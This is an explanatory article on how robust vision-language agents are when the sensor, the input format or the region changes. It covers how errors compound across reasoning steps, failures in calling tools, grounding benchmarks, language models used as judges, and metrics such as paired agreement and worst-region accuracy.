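# Robustness of visual reasoning in vision-language agents when the input modality or the region changes

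## What does a vision-language agent do with a scene, and what can change around it?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, sometimes with boxes or masks that mark parts of the image. A vision-language agent is a VLM, or a language model with vision tools, that works in several steps, calling other programs and using their results. People use these systems to answer questions about photographs, choose manoeuvres for cars and interpret satellite imagery. The models learn largely from images and captions on the web. In use, their input may be a radar image, a page of text instead of a picture, or an image of a street in a country that rarely appeared in their training data. Researchers call such a difference between training data and data in use a distribution shift, and a robust system still interprets the scene correctly when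 one occurs.

### From pixels to text

A typical VLM has three parts, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists as a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. In the most common design, the encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the patch and its relation to the rest of the picture. The projector converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are in the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the question's text tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one.

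According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging neighbouring patches then reduces the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. Each token corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels. In a satellite image where one pixel covers half a metre of ground, that square is 28 metres wide, enough to fit a couple of small houses. The encoder has already mixed information between patches before the averaging, so the houses don't simply blur together, but the details of one roof still share a vector with whatever is next to it.

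The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. *LRCP* (2026) gives the probability of a whole answer Y as a product over its tokens:

p(Y | F_v, F_t) = ∏ p(y_j | F_v, F_t, y_1, …, y_(j−1))

F_v stands for the visual tokens, F_t for the text tokens of the question, and y_j for the j-th token of the answer. Each new token depends on the image, the question and all the answer tokens before it. If the model writes "bridge" early on when the image shows a dam, that word stays in the context and affects the rest of the answer.

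This design affects robustness in two ways. First, the encoder accepts any array of numbers of the right size. A single-channel radar image copied into the three colour channels produces the same number of visual tokens as a holiday photo, and no standard step in the pipeline flags an image for being of a kind absent from the encoder's training data. Second, a written description of a scene goes to the language model as text tokens, bypassing the encoder and projector. The same facts can therefore reach the language model by two paths, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that both lead to the same answer.

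### The agent loop, and a flooded river

A plain VLM answers in one step, whereas an agent repeats a cycle of thought, tool call and observation. The model writes a short note on what to do next, calls a tool such as an object detector or a map service, and receives the output, which is added to its input for the next note. *Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (Munir, Sheikh et al., 2026) likewise describes agents as systems that break a goal into parts, select tools and use intermediate results to guide later steps. The steps written out before the final answer are called the reasoning trace.

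Suppose that a relief team asks an agent which damaged buildings beside a flooded river its trucks can still reach by road. The agent has a satellite image from before the flood, one from after it, and a road map. A sensible trace would run roughly like this:

1. A segmentation tool marks the water in both images. Subtracting the old river from the new water leaves the flood.
2. A detector draws a box around each building within 100 metres of the flood's edge.
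3. The agent crops each box out of the later image, enlarges it and labels the building as intact or damaged. (The crop goes through the encoder as an image of its own, so a roof that had shared one visual token now has many.)
4. The agent lays the road map over the flood and deletes the stretches of road under water.
5. A route-finding tool checks whether a path remains from the dry main road to each damaged building.

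The answer might be "buildings 4 and 9, by the northern road".

"Building 4" is an example of object-level grounding, which means tying a statement in the reasoning to a particular object in the image, with its class, attributes and location. Here the class is "house", the attribute is a partly collapsed roof, and the location is a box with map coordinates. A VLM might also have correctly answered "two buildings near the bridge" directly from the image, but its output would not have tied that answer to particular objects.

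Researchers score the two tasks differently. In *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing*, a survey of models for satellite and aerial images, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate visual question answering, where an answer is right or wrong, from visual grounding, where the score depends on how far the predicted region overlaps the one an annotator drew. If two buildings are reachable and an agent picks the wrong two, it still gets full marks for the count, even though it would send the truck to the wrong houses.

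After grounding the objects, the agent still has to work out how they relate. Whether a building is reachable depends on the water, the roads and the bridge together. If the road map shows a bridge that the flood has since carried away, and the agent fails to check the image, it gives the wrong answer for every building that can only be reached by that bridge, even though all the boxes and damage labels are correct.

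Munir and colleagues give a related example of an agent that estimates flooded area from images taken before and after a flood. The agent compares the wrong dates, transforms the layers in the wrong order, mixes two coordinate systems and gets a unit conversion wrong, yet it still produces a plausible number. This is an illustration in a position paper, so it does not show how often agents fail this way. It does show how errors can carry forward, since later tools work on what earlier ones produced and an early mistake may become visible only at the end, if at all. A change in modality or region that causes an error at one step can likewise make the final answer wrong without any obvious sign.

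### Two senses of modality

The sky was clear in the flood example, but floods often come with cloud, which blocks an optical satellite's view of the ground. The agent might instead receive an image from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from reflected microwaves and works at night and through cloud. The river, houses and roads have not moved, but the image records different properties of them. Smooth water appears dark because it reflects the radar pulse away from the satellite, and the image has no colour. Zhou and colleagues use "modality" to mean a type of sensor when they sort datasets into RGB (ordinary colour), infrared, multispectral and SAR.

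"Modality" can also mean the way content is presented. In the VLM textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) treats images, text and sound as different projections of one underlying state of the world, which he calls Z. An agent could receive the buildings and road links from the flood as a typed table, as a screenshot of that table, or as a map. The sensor stays the same, but changing the format changes the route the content takes into the model.

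These changes should be treated separately because they differ in what information can be lost. A legible screenshot of a table contains every figure in it, so missing information can't explain why a model answers correctly from one and fails on the other. A change of sensor nearly always adds some information and removes some. A caption puts a photograph into text but can omit details that a question depends on. For example, "A flooded village with several damaged houses" doesn't identify which houses are damaged, so a model that fails on the caption may not have had the information it needed.

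### Three effects of region

The region can also change while the sensor stays the same, for example when the flood is in a different country from the training images. Houses there may have roofs of thatch or corrugated iron instead of tiles, so the same class of object looks different. Object frequencies may also differ, with houses on stilts very common in the new region but rare in the training data. An object's meaning may change too, since a blue plastic sheet over a roof could be a sign of recent storm damage in one town and the ordinary roof covering in another.

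Each effect has a rough counterpart in statistics. Let X be the input, Y the correct label, A the place that supplied the training data and B the place of use. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), which follows a standard vocabulary from 2012, supplies the formulas for the first two definitions below:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same, so P_A(X) ≠ P_B(X) and P_A(Y | X) = P_B(Y | X). A thatched house is an unfamiliar input, and it is still a house.
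- **Label shift**, or prior probability shift: the proportions of the classes change while the members of each class look the same, so P_A(Y) ≠ P_B(Y) and P_A(X | Y) = P_B(X | Y). Houses on stilts become common.
- **Concept shift:** the relation between input and label changes, in the simplest case P_A(Y | X) ≠ P_B(Y | X). The blue sheet no longer means damage.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates concept shift with the names for soft drinks in the United States, where the right word for the same drink depends on the region.

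Real places don't change one term at a time, unfortunately. *GeoNet* (2023), a benchmark for recognising objects and scenes across geographies, splits the joint distribution of images and labels into three factors:

P(x, y) = P(b | y) · P(f | y) · P(y)

The background b is the context, the foreground object f is the design, and the prior P(y) is how common each class is. Under strict label shift, only the prior changes. *GeoNet* argues that context and design also change when the images come from another part of the world, so methods that correct only for class frequencies start from a false assumption. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift under the conditions it sets out. Attributing a model's worse performance abroad to either one therefore requires knowledge about the place.

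Whether the background of an image matters depends on the task. *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (2022) defines context as the task-irrelevant information in an image, roughly the surroundings of the object. That is reasonable if the task is to name a cooking pot, since the kitchen around it doesn't change what it is. In a road scene, however, the surroundings may be the only evidence of which country's rules apply.

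### When the right answer should change

A red triangle that points downward can mean different things in different countries. In UNECE's *Convention On Road Signs And Signals* (1968), a United Nations treaty, the "give way" sign is a downward-pointing white or yellow triangle with a red border and no symbol. Drivers must let traffic on the other road go first, but may continue without stopping if the road is empty. In Japan, a downward-pointing red triangle is the stop sign. The Japan Times (2016) described it as red, with the word *tomare* ("stop") in white, and in use since 1963. The National Police Agency's *Please follow Japan's road signs and markings*, a leaflet for foreign drivers, requires them to stop completely and check left and right. A model that has learned to read a downward-pointing red triangle as "give way" will therefore be wrong at an empty junction in Japan, however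 well it detects triangles.

The Japanese sign is solid red with lettering, while the treaty's is a red outline. CityLab's *Japan Might Change All Its Stop Signs for Confused Foreigners* (2016) noted the Japanese sign's resemblance to the American yield sign, and human visitors can evidently confuse the two. If a model uses only shape and dominant colour, this is concept shift, because one input has two correct labels. The inputs differ for a model that also reads the lettering, so each has one correct label.

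*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) is a set of driving questions from six countries. A red light looks the same everywhere, but turning right at one is generally illegal in Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore, and legal under most conditions in China and the United States. (The comparison is slightly uneven, since traffic in the first three keeps left and a right turn there cuts across oncoming cars.) The questions never name the country, so a model has to infer it from things like number plates and lane markings, and then apply that country's rule.

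All this can be written in Vo's notation with two additions. Let Z be the state of the scene, q the question and r the local rules and conventions. The correct answer is some function A(Z, q, r). The model receives x = g_m(Z), the scene as presented in modality m, rather than Z itself. Changing only m doesn't change A, so the model's answer should stay the same unless g_m has discarded information needed to answer. Changing r can change A even when Z stays the same, but only for some questions. The answer to "must I stop?" may differ between Tokyo and Paris, while the answer to "how many signs are there?" does not.

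A model should give the same answer when only the input modality changes, but that answer may be wrong when the region changes. For example, a driving model that treated every inverted red triangle as a yield sign would be consistent, but it would run stop signs in Japan, which have the same shape and color. Tests of a new modality can therefore compare a model's answers with each other, whereas tests of local rules need a separate answer key for each country.

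The exception for lost information can excuse too much. If the relief team asks which houses have a blue sheet on the roof, a SAR image cannot settle it, and the right response is that the image doesn't show colour. If the team asks where the water is, and the SAR image shows it clearly, a wrong answer is the model's failure. Sometimes the modality and the region change together. A thermal camera records heat, so the lettering on a Japanese stop sign may vanish if the paint and the background give off about the same amount. The sign then appears as a blank triangle, and the model needs a clue to the country from elsewhere in the frame to tell whether the car must stop.

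## How do agents reason step by step from objects, and where do they fail?

Suppose an agent receives an aerial photograph of a flooded town, in which each pixel covers half a metre of ground, and has to work out how far the bridge is from the nearest house with an intact roof. It can call tools that draw boxes around named objects, describe what is inside a box and do arithmetic. The task takes about five steps, and each can go wrong in its own way:

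1. Find the objects. A detector returns one box for the bridge and twelve for houses. It may miss a house, or put a box around a lorry and label it "house".
2. Read their attributes. The agent calls for a description of each roof and keeps the seven houses whose roofs are intact. It may mistake a tarpaulin for a sound roof, or attach a correct description to the wrong box.
3. Relate them. The agent compares distances and picks the intact house closest to the bridge. It may drop a condition along the way and pick the nearest house of any kind.
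4. Calculate. The centres of the two boxes lie at pixels (400, 300) and (580, 540), which puts them √(180² + 240²) = 300 pixels apart, or 150 metres. An agent that forgets the scale of the image gets 300 metres.
5. Answer. The agent writes "150 metres". It may instead repeat a number from an earlier step, or use a format that the receiving program can't read.

A mistake in step 1 carries forward. In the earlier flood example, if the detector misses the nearest intact house, the answer is wrong even if every later step is right.

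### How errors accumulate

Let p_i be the probability that step i is right when every step before it was right. The probability of a flawless chain of n steps is then

P(all right) = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n

If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets all five steps of a chain right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 80% per step, this falls to 33%. A change of sensor or country that caused this ten-point drop at every step would therefore lower accuracy on the whole chain by 26 points.

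A robot experiment produced results very close to these numbers. *MultihopSpatial* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the open model Qwen3-VL-4B as the visual part of a robot controller and tested it on CALVIN, a simulation where a robot must carry out five instructions in a row. The robot completed the first task in 92.4% of sequences, the first two in 81.8% and all five in 59.9%. Dividing the completion rate at each task by the rate at the previous one shows that the robot completed each later task in 88 to 91% of the sequences that reached it. Extra training on spatial questions raised first-task success by only 0.6 points, to 93.0%, but five-task success by 7 points, to 66.9%.

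The formula itself doesn't assume independence. The assumption comes in when someone measures how often each step succeeds on its own and multiplies the results. Those figures usually mix easy and hard images. Imagine that half the photographs are clear, and every step on them succeeds, while the other half are hazy, and each step on them succeeds with probability 0.8. The average step is right 90% of the time, as before. But the chain succeeds on all the clear images and on 33% of the hazy ones, which makes 66% overall instead of 59%. Errors that cluster on the same images do less damage to the total than errors scattered at random. (A new sensor, unfortunately, can make all the images hazy at once.)

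A model can also reach the right answer after a wrong step. In *MAGIC*, Wu, Seoh and colleagues (2026) had people check the reasoning of four VLMs sentence by sentence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best, with 61% of its sentences right. Responses in the test set averaged about 12 sentences, so if errors were independent, only 0.61¹², or 0.3%, of responses that long would have no errors. Yet 70% of the model's final answers were right. In one published example, a model looked for a pot to the right of a person and said it was on a table when it was on the ground, but still correctly answered that the pot held flowers.

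Models also sometimes repair their mistakes. Wu and colleagues inserted wrong steps into models' reasoning and told them to continue, correcting any errors they noticed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B corrected 47% of the inserted errors, its 7B version 35% and LLaVA-OneVision 7B 26%. Multiplying the step rates therefore predicts final-answer accuracy poorly, though the models left most of the inserted errors uncorrected.

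### Failures in calling tools

An agent has to operate its tools as well as understand the scene, and many of the failures that benchmarks record are errors in using the tools. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) contains 828 tasks on 716 images and 112 videos, from six environments: general visual reasoning, web browsing, security and surveillance, driving, sports and mathematics. The agents had 14 tools, including a text reader, an object counter, a calculator and a web search, and the questions never named the tools to use. GPT-4o drafted the questions and the reference traces, which human annotators then corrected.

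The scoring has three levels. For single steps, a grounding score measures whether the agent refers to the right objects, regions and attributes, and two other scores measure whether it chooses the right tool and uses it correctly. Four scores rate the reasoning as a whole for logical consistency, use of context, factual correctness and completeness. Goal accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct.

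With GPT-4o as the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025) had the highest goal accuracy, at 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 40%, GPT-4o 37% and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B 36%. The paper's abstract reports "less than 50% full-chain success", but the matching results measure only final answers. They don't measure how often the whole chain was right, which can't be more often than the final answer or any single step was right.

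Ashraf and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. For o4-mini, 86% of 559 errors were format errors, meaning arguments in broken JSON (a strict text format for structured data), several tool calls in one step, or a final answer in the wrong form. The share for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 77%. For GPT-4o, 46% of errors were in format, 36% were in reading the image or the positions of things in it, and 18% were cases where the model did nothing. These are shares of errors, so a model with fewer format errors will show a larger share of visual mistakes even if its image reading is no worse. The visual mistakes were also sorted crudely, by matching keywords between the model's output and the reference.

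In one example, InternVL3-8B failed to carry a result forward. Asked how many types of vehicle appear in a video and how many are parked, it recorded two motorcycles and one car in its steps, then gave a total of six vehicles. The reference answer is four: two motorcycles, a pickup and a car. The reference answer's justification mentions three motorcycles, so human correction evidently did not catch every error.

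Format errors complicate any test of robustness. If a model fails on a radar image of a ship because it left out a bracket, the result doesn't show whether it recognised the ship. A program that repairs brackets could raise the score without improving the model's ability to recognise objects.

Satellite imagery brings in scale and units, as in the bridge question. Shabbir, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkGeo*, wrote 436 tasks on optical satellite and aerial images, of which 148 concern disasters and changes over time. Their 14 tools fall into perception (finding, describing, counting and segmenting objects, and detecting changes), logic (calculation and equation solving) and operation (drawing on the image, searching the web). The main results for five of the models, all from 2023 to early 2025, were as follows, in per cent:

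| Model | Right tool | Right arguments | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 73.2 | 37.7 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 63.8 | 33.3 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6 | 18.8 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.2 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

Arguments are the inputs that the agent passes to a tool, such as a box or the numbers in a sum. Even the best model got the arguments right only about half as often as it chose the right tool. In the flood task, an agent making this kind of error would call the calculator at the right moment but give it the wrong pixels.

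The answer scores in the last column need caution, because Mistral-7B never produced a correct argument yet finished about one question behind GPT-4o. It can hardly have reached those answers through the tools, so some must be lucky guesses or the result of generous marking. A second answer score, which Shabbir and colleagues describe as accuracy under image grounding, separates the two models better, with GPT-4o at 20.0% and Mistral-7B at 5.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.3% on arguments in the step-by-step test but 85% on perception tools when it worked through whole tasks, which suggests that the argument score partly measures conformity to an expected format.

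Visual tool use was still hard for leading models of late 2025 and early 2026. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that call tools based on images, covers 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest success rate, at 48.8%. GPT-5.4 did better with more extended thinking, completing 29.1% of tasks with none, 36.1% with a medium amount and 41.5% with a large amount. The tasks differ from those of the older benchmarks, so these figures can't measure progress since GPT-4o.

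### Right answers without the right object

In a multiple-choice test, a model can pick the right option without having found the object. Lee and colleagues closed off this route by asking for a box as well. Ten trained annotators wrote 4,500 questions that combine up to three conditions, or "hops": an attribute, a position and a relation. A three-hop question might ask for the round cup (attribute) on someone's right (position) that is furthest away (relation). The model chooses one of four options and gives the coordinates of a box around the object. The answer counts only if the option is right and the box overlaps the annotator's box sufficiently. The measure of overlap is intersection over union:

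IoU = area shared by the two boxes ÷ total area that they cover together

On three-hop questions, GPT-5.2-Thinking (December 2025) chose the right option 45.8% of the time, but only 9.4% of its responses had both the right option and an acceptable box, meaning one that met the 0.5 threshold. Over all questions, Gemini 3 Pro led on both measures, with 64.7% for the right option alone and 40.6% for the right option with an acceptable box. The ranking changes a great deal when the box is also required. Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 7th to 29th of the 37 models, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B rises from 25th to 10th. On average, 59% of correct choices came without an acceptable box.

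GPT-5.2-Thinking's fall comes mostly from poor localisation and very little from the number of hops. Its boxes were already poor on the easiest questions, which need only one hop. When these questions took the camera's point of view, the model chose the correct answer in 76.4% of cases, but it both chose correctly and drew an accurate box in only 11.7%.

Lee and colleagues go further and conclude that models with almost no acceptable boxes answer through shortcuts, without any spatial understanding. The data don't establish this, because a model might identify the right cup but be bad at writing down its coordinates, especially if its training included little practice in doing so. Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 did much better at giving coordinates than GPT-5.2 and Claude. The distinction matters for claims about what a model has understood, though not for a robot arm, which needs the coordinates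 either way.

Extra hops themselves reduce accuracy. Averaged over all 37 models, multiple-choice accuracy from the camera's point of view fell from 66.2% with one hop to 42.1% with three. From the viewpoint of someone in the scene, it fell from 31.9% to 17.7%. Because 17.7% is below the 25% expected from random guessing, the models must be systematically favouring wrong options, perhaps because they read "left" and "right" from the camera's point of view. In one published failure, the task was to identify the farthest rectangular object in front of a seated person. Three models mentioned "in front of" in their reasoning but then chose the farthest rectangular object anywhere, which is the mistake described in step 3 of the flood task.

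Training can improve these scores, but little of the improvement transfers to other benchmarks. After reinforcement learning on 6,791 similar questions, Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 37.8% to 62.9% on multiple choice and from 31.0% to 53.8% when the box was required. On five other spatial benchmarks, it gained 0.2 to 2.8 points.

Wu and colleagues draw numbered boxes on each photograph, some around regions that matter to the question and others around distractors, so that the model can refer to regions by number as it reasons instead of writing coordinates. The relevant regions come from object annotations and from eye-tracking recordings of people who answered the same questions correctly. The grounding score is an F1 score, combining precision (the share of the boxes a model mentions that are relevant) with recall (the share of the relevant boxes that it mentions). People check the reasoning steps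 separately, and an automated judge marks the final answers.

Scoring answers and boxes separately shows differences that a single score would hide. Of the 15 models tested on the 698 questions, GPT-4.1 gave the most correct answers (71.8%), and its boxes had an F1 of 63.7. Gemma 3 12B had the best F1 (67.7) but answered only 50.0% of the questions correctly. QvQ-72B, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned 89% of the relevant boxes, but fewer than half of the boxes it mentioned were relevant. It tended to go through every box in the picture, even after it had found the answer.

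Attending to the right regions helps a model answer correctly, but the model can still misjudge what is there, such as a roof. The paper states that accuracy climbs "almost linearly" with this attention, but its table supports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of about 0.4 between F1 and full-answer accuracy across the 15 models. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning with boxes nearly doubled its F1, from 43.2 to 82.2, but raised its answer accuracy only from 51.0% to 58.1%.

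### Language models as judges

Checking thousands of traces by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model to grade them. This works fairly well for final answers, because comparing "beige" with "tan" is easy when the judge has the correct answer. Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and it agreed with human labels on 91.5% of 698 answers.

Reasoning steps are harder to score because several routes can lead to the same answer and a step may be partly right. Even human annotators disagreed on some steps in Wu and colleagues' study, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

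Ashraf and colleagues report a correlation between judges of 0.98 for final answers but only 0.34 for grounding. They present these figures as agreement among GPT-4o, Qwen-14B and people. However, the published scores that the two automated judges gave to ten models are enough to reproduce both numbers, so the high figure is no evidence of agreement with people. The human scores appear in a separate table, for five models on 50 tasks (the paper elsewhere gives the sample as 100 or 120). Set side by side, the grounding scores look like this:

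| Model | GPT-4o as judge | Qwen-14B as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o ranks first when GPT-4o is the grader but last when people are, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks higher with human graders. GPT-4o may favour its own output, or its reasoning may be closer to the reference traces because it drafted them. Ashraf and colleagues conclude that their judges show no systematic favouritism, which is hard to reconcile with these rankings, even allowing for the small human sample.

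The choice of judge also affects the headline result. When Qwen-14B is the judge, o4-mini's goal accuracy is 53% instead of 45%, so not every model stays below half. Human graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%, while GPT-4o gave it 40%. Part of that difference may come from an easier sample. The human graders could also replay the tools, inspect the images and overlook harmless formatting faults.

A judge that sees only the trace can't check whether "the dark area is water" is true of a given radar image. Adding the image helps only if the judge can interpret radar images, and it may share the agent's weakness. Boxes and numerical answers avoid this problem because a simple program can compare them with a human annotation, using overlap for the boxes.

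## How is robustness to a new modality or region measured?

The simplest measurement compares a model's accuracy before and after the change. If a₁ is its accuracy on familiar data and a₂ its accuracy on the new sensor or region, then

accuracy drop = a₁ − a₂

retention = a₂ / a₁

A model that answers 75% of questions correctly from optical images and 55% from radar images has a drop of 20 points and a retention of 73%. The two measures can rank models differently. A weaker model that falls from 40% to 25% has a smaller drop, 15 points, but a lower retention, 63%.

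Neither measure accounts for guessing. If every question has four options, random guesses are right 25% of the time, so the first model's lead over guessing falls from 50 points to 30, which is 60% of the original lead. A model that guesses in both conditions has a retention of 100%. The real floor may be above 25%. Researchers can check this with a blind test, which gives the model the same questions without the image.

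### Pairing the same item in two forms

A paired test gives the same item in two forms, so that researchers can compare the answers one by one. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, for instance, present each item as an image, as text and as a mixture of the two. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about a set of places, once from an optical image and once from a radar image:

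| | Right from radar | Wrong from radar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from optical | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Wrong from optical | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Joint accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right in both forms, here 50%. Agreement is the share on which it gives the same answer in both forms, right or wrong. The 50 items in the first cell count towards agreement, and the 30 that the model got right in only one form don't. The table doesn't show how many of the other 20 count, because a model that is wrong in both forms may have picked the same wrong option or two different ones. Agreement is therefore between 50% and 70%.

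A benchmark that published only the two accuracies would reveal much less. They constrain the joint accuracy J only to the range

max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(a₁, a₂)

which is 30% to 55% here. At 55%, the model loses 20 of the items it got right from optical images and gains none. At 30%, it loses 45 and gains 25. The drop is 20 points in both cases, but the practical consequences differ. In the second case at least one sensor gives the right answer on every item, so combining them could help a great deal. In the first, the radar image never rescues a question that the optical image got wrong.

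Pairing also makes the estimate of the drop more precise. The standard error of the drop is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where b is the number of questions answered correctly only from optical images, c is the number answered correctly only from radar, and n is the total number of questions. For the counts in the table, the standard error is 5.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 30 points. Two separate sets of 100 questions with the same accuracies would give an interval of 7 to 33 points.

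Accuracy can stay similar even when results on individual items change a lot. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared agents' results on matched tasks with differently worded prompts. Accuracy varied little across wordings, but the item-by-item differences between wordings varied much more than those between repeated runs of the same prompt.

Benchmarks use the word "consistency" for several of these quantities. In *MIBench* (2026), a model is consistent on an item if it makes the same choice in every variation of the input, so a model that always picks option A would be perfectly consistent. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a test on paired optical and infrared aerial video, groups related questions and squares the share that the model answers correctly, so three right out of four scores 0.56 instead of 0.75. This score measures correctness, and by default the model receives video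 from both sensors at once, so a high score doesn't show that the model would give the same answers from infrared alone.

*BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of cultural knowledge, describes its agreement score as the share of questions on which a model's predictions match between the text version and the version with an image. GPT-4o got 63.4% right from text, 92.0% with the image and 60.8% in both, which leaves 5.5% wrong in both. Adding 60.8 and 5.5 gives 66.3%, the published agreement score, and the same sum reproduces the score for each of the other seven models in the table. The score evidently counts any two wrong answers to a question as a match, even if they differ, so it is an upper limit on the share of predictions that actually match.

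*BLEnD-Vis* treats the gap between accuracy and joint accuracy as a sign of fragility, since many answers that are right in one form are wrong in the other. For GPT-4o, almost all of these mismatches were right with the image and wrong with text alone. It kept 96% of its correct text answers when given the image, but only 66% of its correct image answers when given text alone. The image may simply have supplied information that the text did not.

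### Regions have no twins

Researchers can test a change of modality on the same scene, such as a river that a satellite records with both an optical camera and radar. A change of region replaces the river with a different one, so researchers usually have to compare different items, which may differ in difficulty.

This can produce a regional gap where none exists. Imagine a model that answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, wherever the images come from. In region A, 75% of the test questions are easy, and in region B only 25% are:

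Region A: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

Region B: 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%

The benchmark shows a 20-point gap between regions A and B, although the model does equally well in both on questions of equal difficulty. The gap disappears if easy and hard questions each count for half the score in both regions, because the model then scores 70% in each. Any other weighting would also work, as long as it is the same for both regions.

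Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put this in general form. A benchmark score is an average of the model's performance at each level of difficulty, weighted by how many questions sit at that level, and a researcher can replace those weights with the mix that matters in use. To estimate difficulty, they use item response theory, a method from educational testing. It models the probability that model j solves item i as

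P(correct) = σ(θ_j − b_i)

where θ_j is the model's ability, b_i is the item's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They applied it to 25 benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, coding and medicine. In 10 of them, turning the actual distribution of difficulty into an even one would mean moving the items by an average of at least a tenth of the whole range.

Applied to regions, this method can erase a real gap, because it infers difficulty from the models' own failures. If every model learned mostly from European and American photographs, an ordinary Nigerian kitchen could be rated "hard" merely because it is unfamiliar, and reweighting would then remove the regional difference it was supposed to measure. The difficulty ratings must come from another source, such as people who live in the region, or measurable properties like blur, crowding and object size. The raw score also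 still matters to users in region B, who get a wrong answer 40% of the time whatever the reason.

### What the missing training data cost

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real distribution shifts, accounts for differences in difficulty by changing the baseline. One of its tasks is to find heads of wheat in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. Comparing accuracy in Europe with accuracy in North America would therefore mix the effect of density with the effect of unfamiliar images.

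One way to measure robustness is to keep the test images fixed and change the training data. One model trains without the test region, and another trains on a mixture that includes it, with a training set of similar size. The difference between their scores estimates how much the missing data lowers performance. On wheat images, the model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% and the other scored 49.6%. On FMoW-WILDS, where the task is to name the use of land or buildings in satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% for the model trained on the mixture and 32.3% for the other.

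Comparison with the baseline can also rule out distribution shift as the cause of a gap in accuracy. Koh and colleagues studied records of police stops in New York, using a model to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly by race and location, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results didn't reduce the differences. They concluded that the data were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

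The gaps in *WILDS* are not typical of all shifts, since Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large gaps. They considered a driving dataset with images from several locations but left it out because the change of location caused no appreciable drop in performance. The method also requires retraining. Outsiders can retrain a small open model but not a commercial VLM, so tests of commercial VLMs usually lack this baseline.

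With more than two regions, two further figures describe the differences:

worst-region accuracy = the lowest a_r over all regions r

spread = the highest a_r − the lowest a_r

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) uses an unweighted mean over regions, so a region with few images counts as much as one with many. It also excludes FMoW's leftover category, "Other", from the regional results.

Worst-region accuracy may reflect when the images were taken as well as where. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the familiar FMoW-WILDS images date from 2002 to 2013 and the final test images from 2016 to 2018. The worst region is usually Africa, which has fewer training images than any region except Oceania. But Koh and colleagues found that the regional differences appeared only when the test images also came from later years. The 32.3% therefore reflects both the later period and the region.

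### Dividing the data

What a robustness score measures depends on how researchers split the data. In a leave-one-region-out test, they train a model on every region but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each region. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses this protocol on PACS, a dataset whose four "regions" are styles of picture. With standard training, accuracy was 93.2% when photographs were the unseen style and 37.6% when sketches were. The average across all four styles was 62.2%, which is far from both figures. Sketches may also be harder even for a model trained on them, which this design can't rule out.

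Training on a single region is a harder test than training on four, because the training images don't show how roofs vary between regions. A single-region training set is usually smaller as well, so a fair comparison between the two designs uses the same number of training images for each.

A random split is the easiest to make but the most likely to give misleading results, because nearby places tend to resemble each other (spatial autocorrelation). If researchers cut a satellite image into tiles and assign them at random, most test tiles end up beside a training tile that shows the same field or housing estate. *Data-efficient crack quantification in lithium-ion cathodes using foundation model transfer* (2026) calculates the odds for microscope images, and the same arithmetic applies to maps. With 20% of tiles in the test set, the chance that all four neighbours of a test tile are also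 in the test set is 0.2⁴, or about 0.002, so almost every test tile has a neighbour in the training data.

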